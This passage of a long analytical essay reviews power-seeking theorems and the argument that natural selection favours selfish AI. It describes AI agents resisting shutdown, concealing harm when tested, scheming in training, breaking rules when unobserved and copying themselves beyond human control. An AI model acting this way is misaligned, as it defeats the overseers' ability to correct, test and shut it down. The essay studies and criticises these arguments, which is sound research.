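*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extended this reasoning to a much larger class of problems. Its model is a Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them. The process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function R gives every state a number. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent cares about the future. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Let V*(s) be that total when the agent starts in state s.

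The power of a state is the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent is already there and cannot change it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a machine that has shut down for good has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A machine that can move to any of three outcomes and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

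An optimal agent does not necessarily seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a small network of states in which one route leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the route to the less powerful position is best two times out of three, because going through the more powerful one is usually a detour.

The theorem therefore requires a kind of symmetry. Suppose the possibilities after action A include a copy of the possibilities after action B, with different states in the matching positions. Swapping the rewards of the matching states then turns any reward function that makes B better into one that makes A better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so those that favour B cannot outnumber those that favour A. In the small example, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the kitchen turns every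 goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on.

Here, "most reward functions" means that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour A as favour B. The two numbers may be equal, but if A offers strictly more than B, more rearrangements favour A than B for at least some reward functions. This count gives every rearrangement the same weight, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, so a reward function that a developer might plausibly write counts no more than one that rewards a robot for standing two centimetres to the left of a doorway.

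Their result about shutdown applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. A machine that has shut down can never reach another state, whereas a running machine can usually settle into many different ones, so avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost ends the game forever, while a living player can settle into thousands of different patterns of movement. If the rules stayed the same but the scoring were arbitrary, staying alive would still usually be the best strategy.

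Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. They caution that agents usually see only part of a real environment, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that developers try to specify good rewards.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

The most obvious weakness is the assumption that the agent acts optimally, which no real system does outside very simple tasks. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces this with a much weaker assumption. The paper covers any procedure whose choice depends on an adjustable setting, such as a goal. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if systematically changing the setting turns choices of A into choices of B.

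One example involves no reasoning. A procedure takes a number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1, and chooses B otherwise. Replacing 1 with any other number changes the choice from A to B, so five of the six settings lead to B. If B stands for a large set of outcomes, such as everything Pac-Man can do while alive, most settings lead to survival. The tendency therefore doesn't depend on perfect rationality, and it could arise in any training method that developers can aim at many goals.

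Turner and Tadepalli also describe a stubborn procedure, which chooses A whatever the setting. The theorem does not apply to it. An AI system that accepted shutdown whatever its task would be stubborn in this sense. Developers could try to build one, and the theorem has no bearing on whether they would succeed.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for what the agent has learned. They assume that training gives the agent a goal that fits all the rewards it received. Many goals would fit, as in the maze with the green arrows. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If any of these goals favours shutdown, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state to which the agent could keep returning. The new goal fits the training rewards equally well, but favours carrying on.

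This argument requires a patient agent. In the model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. At a discount rate of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total, so the agent would prefer shutdown only if its single reward exceeded 100. An agent that cared only about the next few steps might well prefer to shut down.

Krakovna and Kramar improve on the original theorem by counting only the goals that training has not ruled out. However, their result still requires training to leave the value of shutdown open. Developers can include shutdown in training, and even if they don't, a system may apply what it has learned about following instructions to shutdown. Whether it does depends on which of the goals that fit the training rewards it has learned, and the swap doesn't show which ones those are.

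### What random goals would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He then asks which actions those desires would make rational, which is a different question from whether power would be useful to have. For example, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible could use great wealth, but it would fail at its task if it stopped to acquire some.

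For a single decision, Gallow proves that random desires are just as likely to favour one action over another as the reverse, however different their consequences. This is why the agent in the small example prefers shutdown half the time if chance decides what happens afterwards. He does find a bias when there are three or more actions, but it is towards leaving less to chance. Suppose that an agent's desires for different outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of an action then has a standard deviation of

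σ × √(sum over outcomes of P(outcome)²).

The value of an action with a certain outcome has a standard deviation of σ, while the value of one that leads to four equally likely outcomes has half that. Averaging over several outcomes brings the value closer to the middle, so the certain action is more often the best, and also more often the worst. The effect is modest in Gallow's illustration, where three actions have chances of 38%, 33% and 29% of being best. It could also make survival less likely to be the best action, because a powerful new agent may make the future less predictable by staying around.

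When agents make decisions in sequence, Gallow finds two more biases. They tend to preserve their current desires, as Bostrom expected, and to choose actions that give them more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concludes that the biases he found at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

Gallow and Turner both find that an agent with unknown goals will tend to keep more options open when it makes choices in sequence, but they disagree about whether this counts as seeking power. Keeping options open can involve gaining power over others, but it can also mean renting instead of buying, or leaving a forest standing. An agent that got rid of humanity might even lose options, since there would be fewer agents left to interact with.

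*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges even the bias towards preserving goals. It argues that an agent can give up a goal without failing to take the means to its goals, because after the change it no longer has the old one. This may be right about what rationality requires, but Omohundro's robot would still resist a switch to playing checkers, whether or not the switch would be irrational. The objection matters more for agents that do not choose by predicting how well their current goals will be met.

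### Whether counting is evidence

A more basic objection is that developers do not pick goals at random. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main target was the claim that trained systems will probably scheme because so many possible goals would give them reason to. Scheming here means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Belrose and Pope pointed out that the same kind of argument leads to a false conclusion about neural networks. The overwhelming majority of functions that fit a network's training data produce nonsense on new data. If counting functions showed what training produces, trained networks would almost never work on new data, but they routinely do.

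Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that they had counted the wrong things. He thinks a sensible argument counts the programs that training could produce and gives simpler ones more weight, rather than treating every possible behaviour alike. That would explain why networks work on new data. But with this reply he also concedes the main point, because the conclusion now depends mostly on the weights, which have to come from knowledge of how training behaves. A proof that only counts rearrangements of rewards doesn't include that knowledge.

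The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the power-seeking theorems themselves. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he objects that they assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, so at most they show that designers should use some judgement. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he adds that the ways an agent's values could be rearranged need not show how the agent could easily have turned out. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her, far more rearrangements favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit a crime.

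He also describes how the same theorem can support the opposite conclusion. His example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem's standard most reward functions favour going there. We can do the same to the small example by letting the agent choose, when it shuts down, which of 30 colours its status light will show from then on. There are then 30 outcomes with shutdown and three without, so with independent random rewards, shutdown is best with probability 30/33, or about 91%.

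That result implies, implausibly, that we could make AI systems switch themselves off just by giving them a light with 30 colours. An agent would hardly care about the colour of its light, so the 30 outcomes should count as one. But then the probability depends on which differences the agent cares about, and we can't learn that by counting states. If the agent valued the kitchen, the garden and the garage equally, the original odds of three to one would become even. I therefore think Thorstad is right that the bare count is poor evidence about real systems. It would be better evidence if we had independent reason to think that training leaves a system's attitudes to shutdown and to people close to random.

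Turner has come to share much of this scepticism. He wrote in comments on the forum LessWrong that he sometimes imagined retracting the 2019 paper because it might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies are a practical guide to whether trained systems will seek power. In 2024 he posted a memo there, inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, that criticised several common arguments for AI risk, including arguments that count possible goals. The theorem still holds for reward functions and their optimal policies, but Turner objects that people use it to forecast the behaviour of trained systems, which are produced in a very different way.

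### A more general result and its limits

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to preserve what is right in the idea. He drops the assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards and works with decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. He defines an agent as having more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities for the final outcomes. For example, someone with a car and a train ticket has more lotteries to choose from than someone with only the ticket.

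He then considers a "random agent", which maximises expected utility but has unknown goals. He makes three assumptions about how its goals arise. No outcome is more likely than any other to be one that the agent values, no pattern of values is impossible, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. How strongly such an agent favours power depends on what "a wider range" means:

| How the more powerful position compares with the other | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
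|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and some others | More likely than not |
| It extends the range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certain |
| It would offer all the same lotteries and some others if we relabelled the outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| It would extend the range in every direction if we relabelled the outcomes | More likely than not |

Some of the traditional examples follow from these results. A living agent can choose to do nothing, which has much the same consequences as being dead, so survival leaves it with every option that destruction would and usually more. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and computing power come close to extending the range in every direction if they make almost any plan more likely to succeed.

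Real choices rarely fit these patterns neatly, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will favour. His proof for three possible outcomes uses a choice between two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face an even chance of the other two. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

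An easily pleased agent might value two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. It would rather rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1, than promote one of the good ones, which gives it 4/5. An agent that is hard to please might value only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. It would rather promote its favourite, which gives it 3/5, than rule out one of the others, which gives it 1/2. So we can't even say which position is more powerful until we know something about the agent's goals.

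In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin takes a philosophical approach to the same difficulty, arguing that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Tarsney's model provides one, in which an action promotes a goal to the extent that it raises expected utility. But Tarsney's example shows that even with a precise account, the same resource can be worth a lot to one agent and little to another.

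The problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, by which Tarsney means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could get whatever it most wanted, so no other position would be better for it, and being close to absolute power would be almost as attractive. The theorems predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where bids for power are risky and rarely win very much. The formal case is therefore strongest for the scenario in Bostrom's book, in which one system gains a decisive advantage, and weaker for the gradual contest that Carlsmith describes.

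Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are random. But he points out that an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry. That is a fair reply to critics who say the theorems establish only a modest tendency, but it doesn't answer those who deny that random goals are a good model.

### From open options to disempowerment

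None of these theorems includes people whom the agent might overpower. To conclude that an agent that keeps its options open would also disempower humanity, we need further premises about how the agent plans, what obstacles it faces and what it is willing to do to us.

To act on the incentives in the models, an agent has to plan over long periods and choose actions by their outcomes. A system that completes each task as instructed, or that refuses certain actions whatever their consequences, may never do so. Tarsney accepts that an agent might have an aversion to power-seeking. If we knew nothing about its preferences, he says, an aversion would be no more likely than an attraction. But developers do know something about those preferences, because they can train systems to have the aversion, though the training may fail.

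For an agent's power to threaten us, it must also reduce ours. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without disempowering the others. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Such conflict seems likely between people and a misaligned AI that uses land, energy and computer chips on a large scale, but it is an additional assumption.

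Even if there is a conflict, the agent has to want power enough to accept the harm that pursuing it would do. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that many agents would pursue power to some extent from the claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He gives the example that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Cappelen and colleagues make the same point about countries, which often seek power without trying to wipe out all their rivals, perhaps because they value the welfare of people elsewhere at least somewhat.

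The small example shows how much a competing value can matter. Let rewards be evenly spread between 0 and 1, and suppose that the agent can stay on only by harming people. If training has given it an aversion to that harm worth c, it will resist shutdown with probability

3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

With no aversion, the probability is 75%, as before. An aversion worth 0.25 reduces it to about 50%, and one worth 0.5 reduces it to about 27%. However many outcomes are added, the probability can't exceed 1 − c, because no outcome is worth more than 1. If rewards had no upper limit, though, enough extra outcomes would eventually outweigh any fixed aversion. An agent that always sees something more to gain is therefore much more dangerous than one that is easily satisfied, even if both care about people equally.

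Thorstad doubts that training will leave capable systems with so little concern for people. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that modern systems don't take instructions with disastrous literalness, but weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, because a system gives up nothing by describing the right action in a conversation. The shutdown experiments on more recent models are a better test because they let the system act.

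One formal result, which Thorstad discusses alongside Turner's, does connect an agent's goals directly to harm. In a 2015 paper, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares model a superintelligent agent that moves resources between regions of the universe to satisfy its preferences as fully as possible. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever it can use them better elsewhere. If we live in such a region, we lose everything we need. But the agent's indifference to us is an assumption of the model, and an agent that cared enough about our region would leave us the resources we need.

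## The argument from natural selection among AI systems

Samuel Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution to machinery in "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), published four years after *On the Origin of Species*, and expected machines to take over. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote his prediction that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". The two philosophers note that many early predictions of this kind treated evolution as a climb towards greater complexity and intelligence, with machines as the next step. Darwin's theory implies no such climb. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, which is why simple organisms such as bacteria are so abundant.

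*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the modern version of the argument, which doesn't assume that evolution means progress. Hendrycks claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens people's efforts to keep AI safe. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. The argument would still apply if alignment partly succeeded, because some developers could build AI systems that cared about people while others built less scrupulous ones that won more customers.

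He illustrates this with a story about companies that give their agents different rules. One tells its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, and can also commit crimes when they would be profitable and go unnoticed. If the rival's agent earns more, other companies will copy the rival. Managers who have found no errors for months stop checking the agents' work, then give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Each decision makes commercial sense, but together they transfer control from people to AI, which later writers call gradual disempowerment.

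### The Lewontin conditions

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. None of them requires genes, so they can apply to ideas or products as well as to animals.

AI systems already vary, and Hendrycks expects this to continue because users have different needs, such as defence for an army or profit for a company. Variety also has practical advantages. Several models that make different mistakes usually predict better together than any one alone. A varied population is also less likely to fail all at once, just as a farmer who sows several strains is less likely to lose the whole crop to one disease.

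AI systems can inherit traits from earlier systems in several ways. Developers can copy a system, modify it, train a new one on its output or build one that imitates its behaviour. Even when they train a system from scratch, they usually reuse the architecture, data and training environments that worked before.

Web browsers show how products can differ in fitness. Internet Explorer lost its users as more websites stopped working properly in it, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Its successor, Edge, is built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread to a rival's product.

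AI systems do seem to meet all three conditions, but so do many harmless things, including languages, musical genres and car designs, which Hendrycks himself lists as things that evolve. He thinks AI agents are different because they can act for themselves and compete directly with people, and might eventually carry on without us. The conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones.

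### The Price equation and a worked example

Hendrycks appeals to an equation that George Price published in 1970, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let z be the amount of the trait that a system has, w the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ the average number of copies. Let Δz be the average difference between a system's copies and the system itself. Then

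change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the number of copies, which is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The second term, in which E means the average over all systems, measures how much the trait changes during copying, weighted by the number of copies each system leaves. The equation holds for any population because it is an accounting identity.

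Suppose loosely constrained agents, which break rules when doing so is advantageous, make up 10% of a population. Let z be 1 for these agents and 0 for tightly constrained ones, so that the average of z is the loosely constrained share. In each generation, users make an average of 1.1 exact copies of each loosely constrained agent and one of each tightly constrained agent. The average number of copies is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.01, and the covariance between z and the number of copies is 0.11 − 0.101 = 0.009. The second term is zero because the copies are exact. The loosely constrained share therefore rises by 0.009/1.01, or about 0.9 percentage points, to 10.9%.

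Small gains like this compound. The ratio of loosely to tightly constrained agents starts at 1 to 9 and grows by 10% each generation, so the loosely constrained agents make up more than half the population after 24 generations. If users copied the tightly constrained agents 10% faster instead, the loosely constrained share would fall to about 1% over the same period. The agents are identical in both cases, so the outcome depends entirely on which ones users copy faster.

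Developers can also act on the second term. Suppose users still copy loosely constrained agents 10% faster, but safety training tightens the constraints on one in ten of the copies. In the first generation, copying adds 0.9 percentage points to the loosely constrained share and training removes 1.1, so the share falls slightly. With this copying advantage, tightening the constraints on one copy in eleven would be enough to keep the share falling.

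| Generation | Loosely constrained share if users copy those agents 10% faster | If users copy the other agents 10% faster | If users copy loosely constrained agents 10% faster but training tightens one in ten of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 9.2% | 9.8% |
| 24 | 52.3% | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| 48 | 91.5% | 0.1% | 4.5% |

In an appendix, Hendrycks gives stricter conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. One is that copies retain the variation "without developmental bias", meaning that the copying process doesn't itself push the trait in one direction. Safety training is meant to be such a bias, so an AI population could meet Lewontin's three conditions and still become safer, even if users preferred the less safe agents.

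The speed of change depends on how long a generation lasts. If users chose a new round of agents every four months, 24 generations would take eight years. With a new round every day, they would take less than a month. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. That seems possible for software that modifies and tests itself, but people need time to find out which agents serve them better. If they had to choose before they could find out, the changes would be largely random. Formal models by Harris and by Lo and Zhao describe in more detail how such populations change.

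### Why selfish behaviour might spread

Hendrycks thinks AI systems could behave in ways that spread their own designs at people's expense without knowing anything about fitness, just as lions spread their genes without knowing about genes. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother will then mate again sooner. By one estimate, this causes a quarter of all cub deaths. A gene that made lions kill their rivals' cubs would spread faster than one that made them care for every cub.

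Natural selection could favour AI systems that are hard to remove. A company that is cutting costs, for example, is more likely to keep a system that has become part of its daily operations than one it can easily switch off, whether or not the first system tried to become indispensable. A system that pleads not to be switched off, or imitates a dead relative, may survive because its users have become attached to it. Gaining influence or money could also help a system spread, since it could then achieve more for its owner and so attract more users.

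People would try to remove dangerous systems, but their tests might favour those that hide what they do. Hendrycks compares this to the software that Volkswagen installed in its cars to reduce emissions during official tests. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught.

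Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour so broadly that it includes automating a task and leaving people without jobs, as well as helping to build AI systems that perform better but are harder to understand. Selection probably favours selfishness in this sense, but this is little evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Spreadsheets did the work of many clerks without threatening human control of the future. To reach his conclusion, Hendrycks has to show that selection favours the more dangerous traits on his list, such as deception and resistance to being switched off.

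His historical evidence is that AI developers have repeatedly given up transparency for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger, but its reasoning was harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities their developers had not anticipated, and within days of ChatGPT's release, users had gotten it to explain how to build a bomb. This history is good evidence that buyers will accept a system they don't understand if it works better, but weaker evidence that they will accept one that deceives them or resists correction, because those traits harm the buyer.

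### Why human cooperation may not carry over

Natural selection has also produced much cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and people often help strangers. Hendrycks examines several ways such behaviour could have evolved and argues that most of them would lead AI systems to cooperate with one another rather than with us.

Reciprocity makes helping someone worthwhile when they are likely to return the favour, or when the help builds a reputation that leads others to help. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity would protect people only while they had something to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, and AI systems that could do everything better than us might have as little reason to cooperate with humans. This seems right about the distant future he describes, but it applies less to the transition. AI systems that depended on people for electricity,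 chips and repairs would have a lot to lose by betraying them, even if the systems were much more intelligent.

Kin selection favours helping relatives because they tend to carry the same genes. According to a rule due to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, it favours an act of help when

r × b > c,

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but the correct version supports his point. Relatedness between people and AI systems is close to zero, so the rule gives an AI system no reason to make sacrifices for us. Two copies of the same model have a relatedness close to 1, so kin selection might make them very willing to help each other, perhaps at our expense.

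Selection can also act on groups. Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Hendrycks argues that group selection would protect people only if mixed groups of humans and AI systems outcompeted groups of AI systems alone, and he expects the AI-only groups to win once people no longer contribute anything useful. Selection between groups can also make their members vicious to outsiders, as it may have done with chimpanzees.

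The biologist Paul Rainey is more hopeful about groups. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he argues that selection could come to act on a person and an AI device as a pair. If parents passed their device's algorithms on to their children's devices, the combinations that worked well together would persist in the family. This would tie the device's success to its owner's, but only while it spread through the family. A device that also sold copies of itself to strangers could evolve far faster than its human partners and might gain more from those sales than from them.

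Finally, AI systems might reason their way to morality, though Bostrom argued that a system could plan very well without grasping moral truths. Hendrycks adds that these truths might not be good for humans. For example, an AI system might become convinced that it should maximise pleasure, and decide that digital minds would produce more of it than people using the same energy.

He sees more hope in arrangements that people design. Developers could give an AI agent an artificial conscience, a separate component that blocks unacceptable actions even when nobody is watching. Groups of AI systems could band together against any member that tried to seize power, as people often have against bullies. But agents with a conscience would have fewer options than their rivals, and a coalition of AI systems might turn against people. These safeguards would last only if someone made them advantageous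 or forced competitors to adopt them.

### Domestication as the better comparison

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI systems undergo natural selection in a minimal sense that also covers dog breeding. He then predicts traits that selection tends to produce when it is blind, meaning that nobody with foresight chooses which variants survive.

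They rely on Godfrey-Smith's view that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, copies are accurate but not perfect, small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Many organisms also have specialised reproductive cells. Other cases are marginal, such as most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating and so give selection no new variants to work on.

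AI development differs from the clearest cases of natural selection. Much of the variation comes from engineers rather than copying errors, and engineers can replace a whole design instead of changing it gradually. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent merge as well as branch. The most important difference for Boudry and Friederich is that people with some understanding of the systems decide which to keep. The other differences provide little reassurance, since borrowing can spread a dangerous feature as quickly as a useful one.

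Dogs show how much the choice of survivors can matter. Breeders made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. This selection was harsh and met all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it favoured the opposite of selfishness. Breeders gave cocker spaniels floppy ears and soft fur because they liked those features. Saying that the spaniels' genes use these features to manipulate people into making more spaniels explains nothing further and gives no reason to fear spaniels.

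A population is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems have so far been clearly domesticated. People decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. They add that domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could select AI weapons for how well they kill.

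Hendrycks anticipated this objection and replied that competition limits what developers can choose. A developer might prefer a cautious agent but release a bolder one because a rival is about to. He counts such choices as part of natural selection rather than an alternative to it. This is his best reply, and the comparison with dog breeding doesn't fully answer it, since people who breed gentle dogs rarely go bankrupt because others breed vicious ones. How much control developers have depends on whether their customers and the law reward caution.

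He also thinks that selfish agents might understand the tests and pass them by pretending to be docile. Boudry and Friederich find this close to circular, because an agent would have to be selfish already to pretend for that reason. Selection could produce selfishness this way only if deception built up over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

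Suppose, however, that 900 of 1,000 agents are harmless, 80 are openly harmful, and 20 cause harm only when nobody is testing them. A test that catches the 80 reduces the harmful share from 10% to about 2%, but repeating it removes none of the 20. If those 20 also spread 10% faster than the harmless agents, they will make up more than half the population after 40 generations. The argument isn't circular, because the first 20 could arise by accident in training. But it assumes that concealment brings a lasting advantage and that nobody improves the test, and Boudry and Friederich's doubt is strongest against these assumptions.

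### Whether markets reward safety

Boudry and Friederich point out that competition has sometimes made technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had predicted that the race to build cheap reactors would erode standards. It now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents.

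Two differences could make AI harder to control than nuclear reactors. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on well-understood failures such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI system could fail or help criminals in countless ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than the inner workings of AI systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that developers will test general-purpose systems in many different ways, and that breeders got results long before anyone knew about DNA. But breeders also had some nasty surprises, such as potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

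In the aviation example, customers have every reason to reward safety because they are the people who would die in a crash. But when an AI agent deceives regulators or breaks into a competitor's computers, the customer may profit while someone else suffers. Hendrycks compares this to successful companies that pollute the environment. Markets are therefore likely to select against AI systems that noticeably harm their users, but not against those that harm other people, unless courts and regulators make the systems' owners pay.

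Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if people lost control of how AI systems were copied, and the copies varied and competed for money and computing time, blind selection could produce systems that fiercely resisted removal. AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would go feral, as animals do when they escape and begin to choose their own mates. A highly intelligent AI system might instead plan its own evolution. Selection would then no longer be blind, but it would not be under human control either, so this possibility does little to ease worries about disempowerment.

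### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who between them study the evolution of viruses, AI and evolutionary biology, think the feral case may be close. Their paper *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, describes AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use could all undergo Darwinian evolution. In what they call breeder scenarios, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls. These scenarios correspond closely to domestication and ferality, respectively.

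Evolution could work faster in AI than in living things. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute that announced the paper, notes that AI systems could pass on improvements acquired during use and design useful changes instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* relays a comparison with bacteria, which can become resistant to antibiotics by taking genes from quite different bacteria. Similarly, a language model might work out what it needed to survive and copy itself, then find code that did it. Borrowing code this way would make AI evolution more dangerous, although it departs from typical Darwinian evolution.

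Müller and colleagues also argue that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper, similarly argued that physical machines might do serious harm with no more intelligence than an animal, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do. There is plenty of evidence for this in biology. Boudry observes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, even though the organisms that cause such diseases have no plans.

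If this is right, AI systems could cause a catastrophe without being better than people at research or strategy. But germs have killed enormous numbers of people without ending humanity's control of its future. So the comparison with germs is better evidence that evolving software could do great damage and be hard to eliminate than that it would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. The software would probably need much greater abilities to replace or permanently dominate people, and continued evolution might not provide them.

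Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought it was further off. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he noted that the paper's examples from current AI development involve repeated rounds of variation and selection, but that people choose the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage. He therefore counted them as domestication. He explains in *What Does AI Want?* that he turned this essay into a shorter commentary for PNAS. The journal published it in July 2026 as *Domesticated, not feral*.

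In the same month, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeding could go wrong even under human control, because breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks will miss the fault 99% of the time. If the system then carried out ten million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times a day. More testing would help, but only if the tests resembled the conditions of use.

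They also think that breeder conditions can turn into ecosystem conditions. An AI system that deceived people could gain influence over them and use it to get new abilities, including the ability to make copies that vary. They add that some AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. Such copying is necessary for a feral population but not sufficient. If each unauthorised copy made only 0.8 further copies on average before someone deleted it, a single escaped system would lead to about five copies, including itself, before the line died out. If the average stayed above one, the population could keep growing for long enough for selection to act on it.

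Part of their reply is about caution rather than evolution. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, according to which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that policy should respond to the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. This goes well beyond the declaration, under which governments decide which measures are worth their cost. They also support their view of the timing by saying that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's, which is weak evidence in a reply whose title warns against relying on intuition.

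Their main recommendation is complete and centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems, which would prevent ecosystem conditions if governments could enforce it. But officials would first have to know when a system was leaving breeder conditions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem conditions will be hard to use until it can be measured. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not only whether the model is capable or deceptive. Useful measurements would include the average number of further copies that each unauthorised copy makes and whether changes to one copy persist in the next.

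### Selection for seeming useful

Selection under human control might instead make AI systems increasingly obliging. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that living things value survival because they must constantly maintain themselves, and because natural selection eliminated those that failed to. Language models, by contrast, produce things for people and get their goals from their users. Heylighen therefore thinks they have no drive to preserve themselves, dominate others or compete for resources. If so, selecting them for usefulness would probably make them more submissive, and their typical fault would be sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

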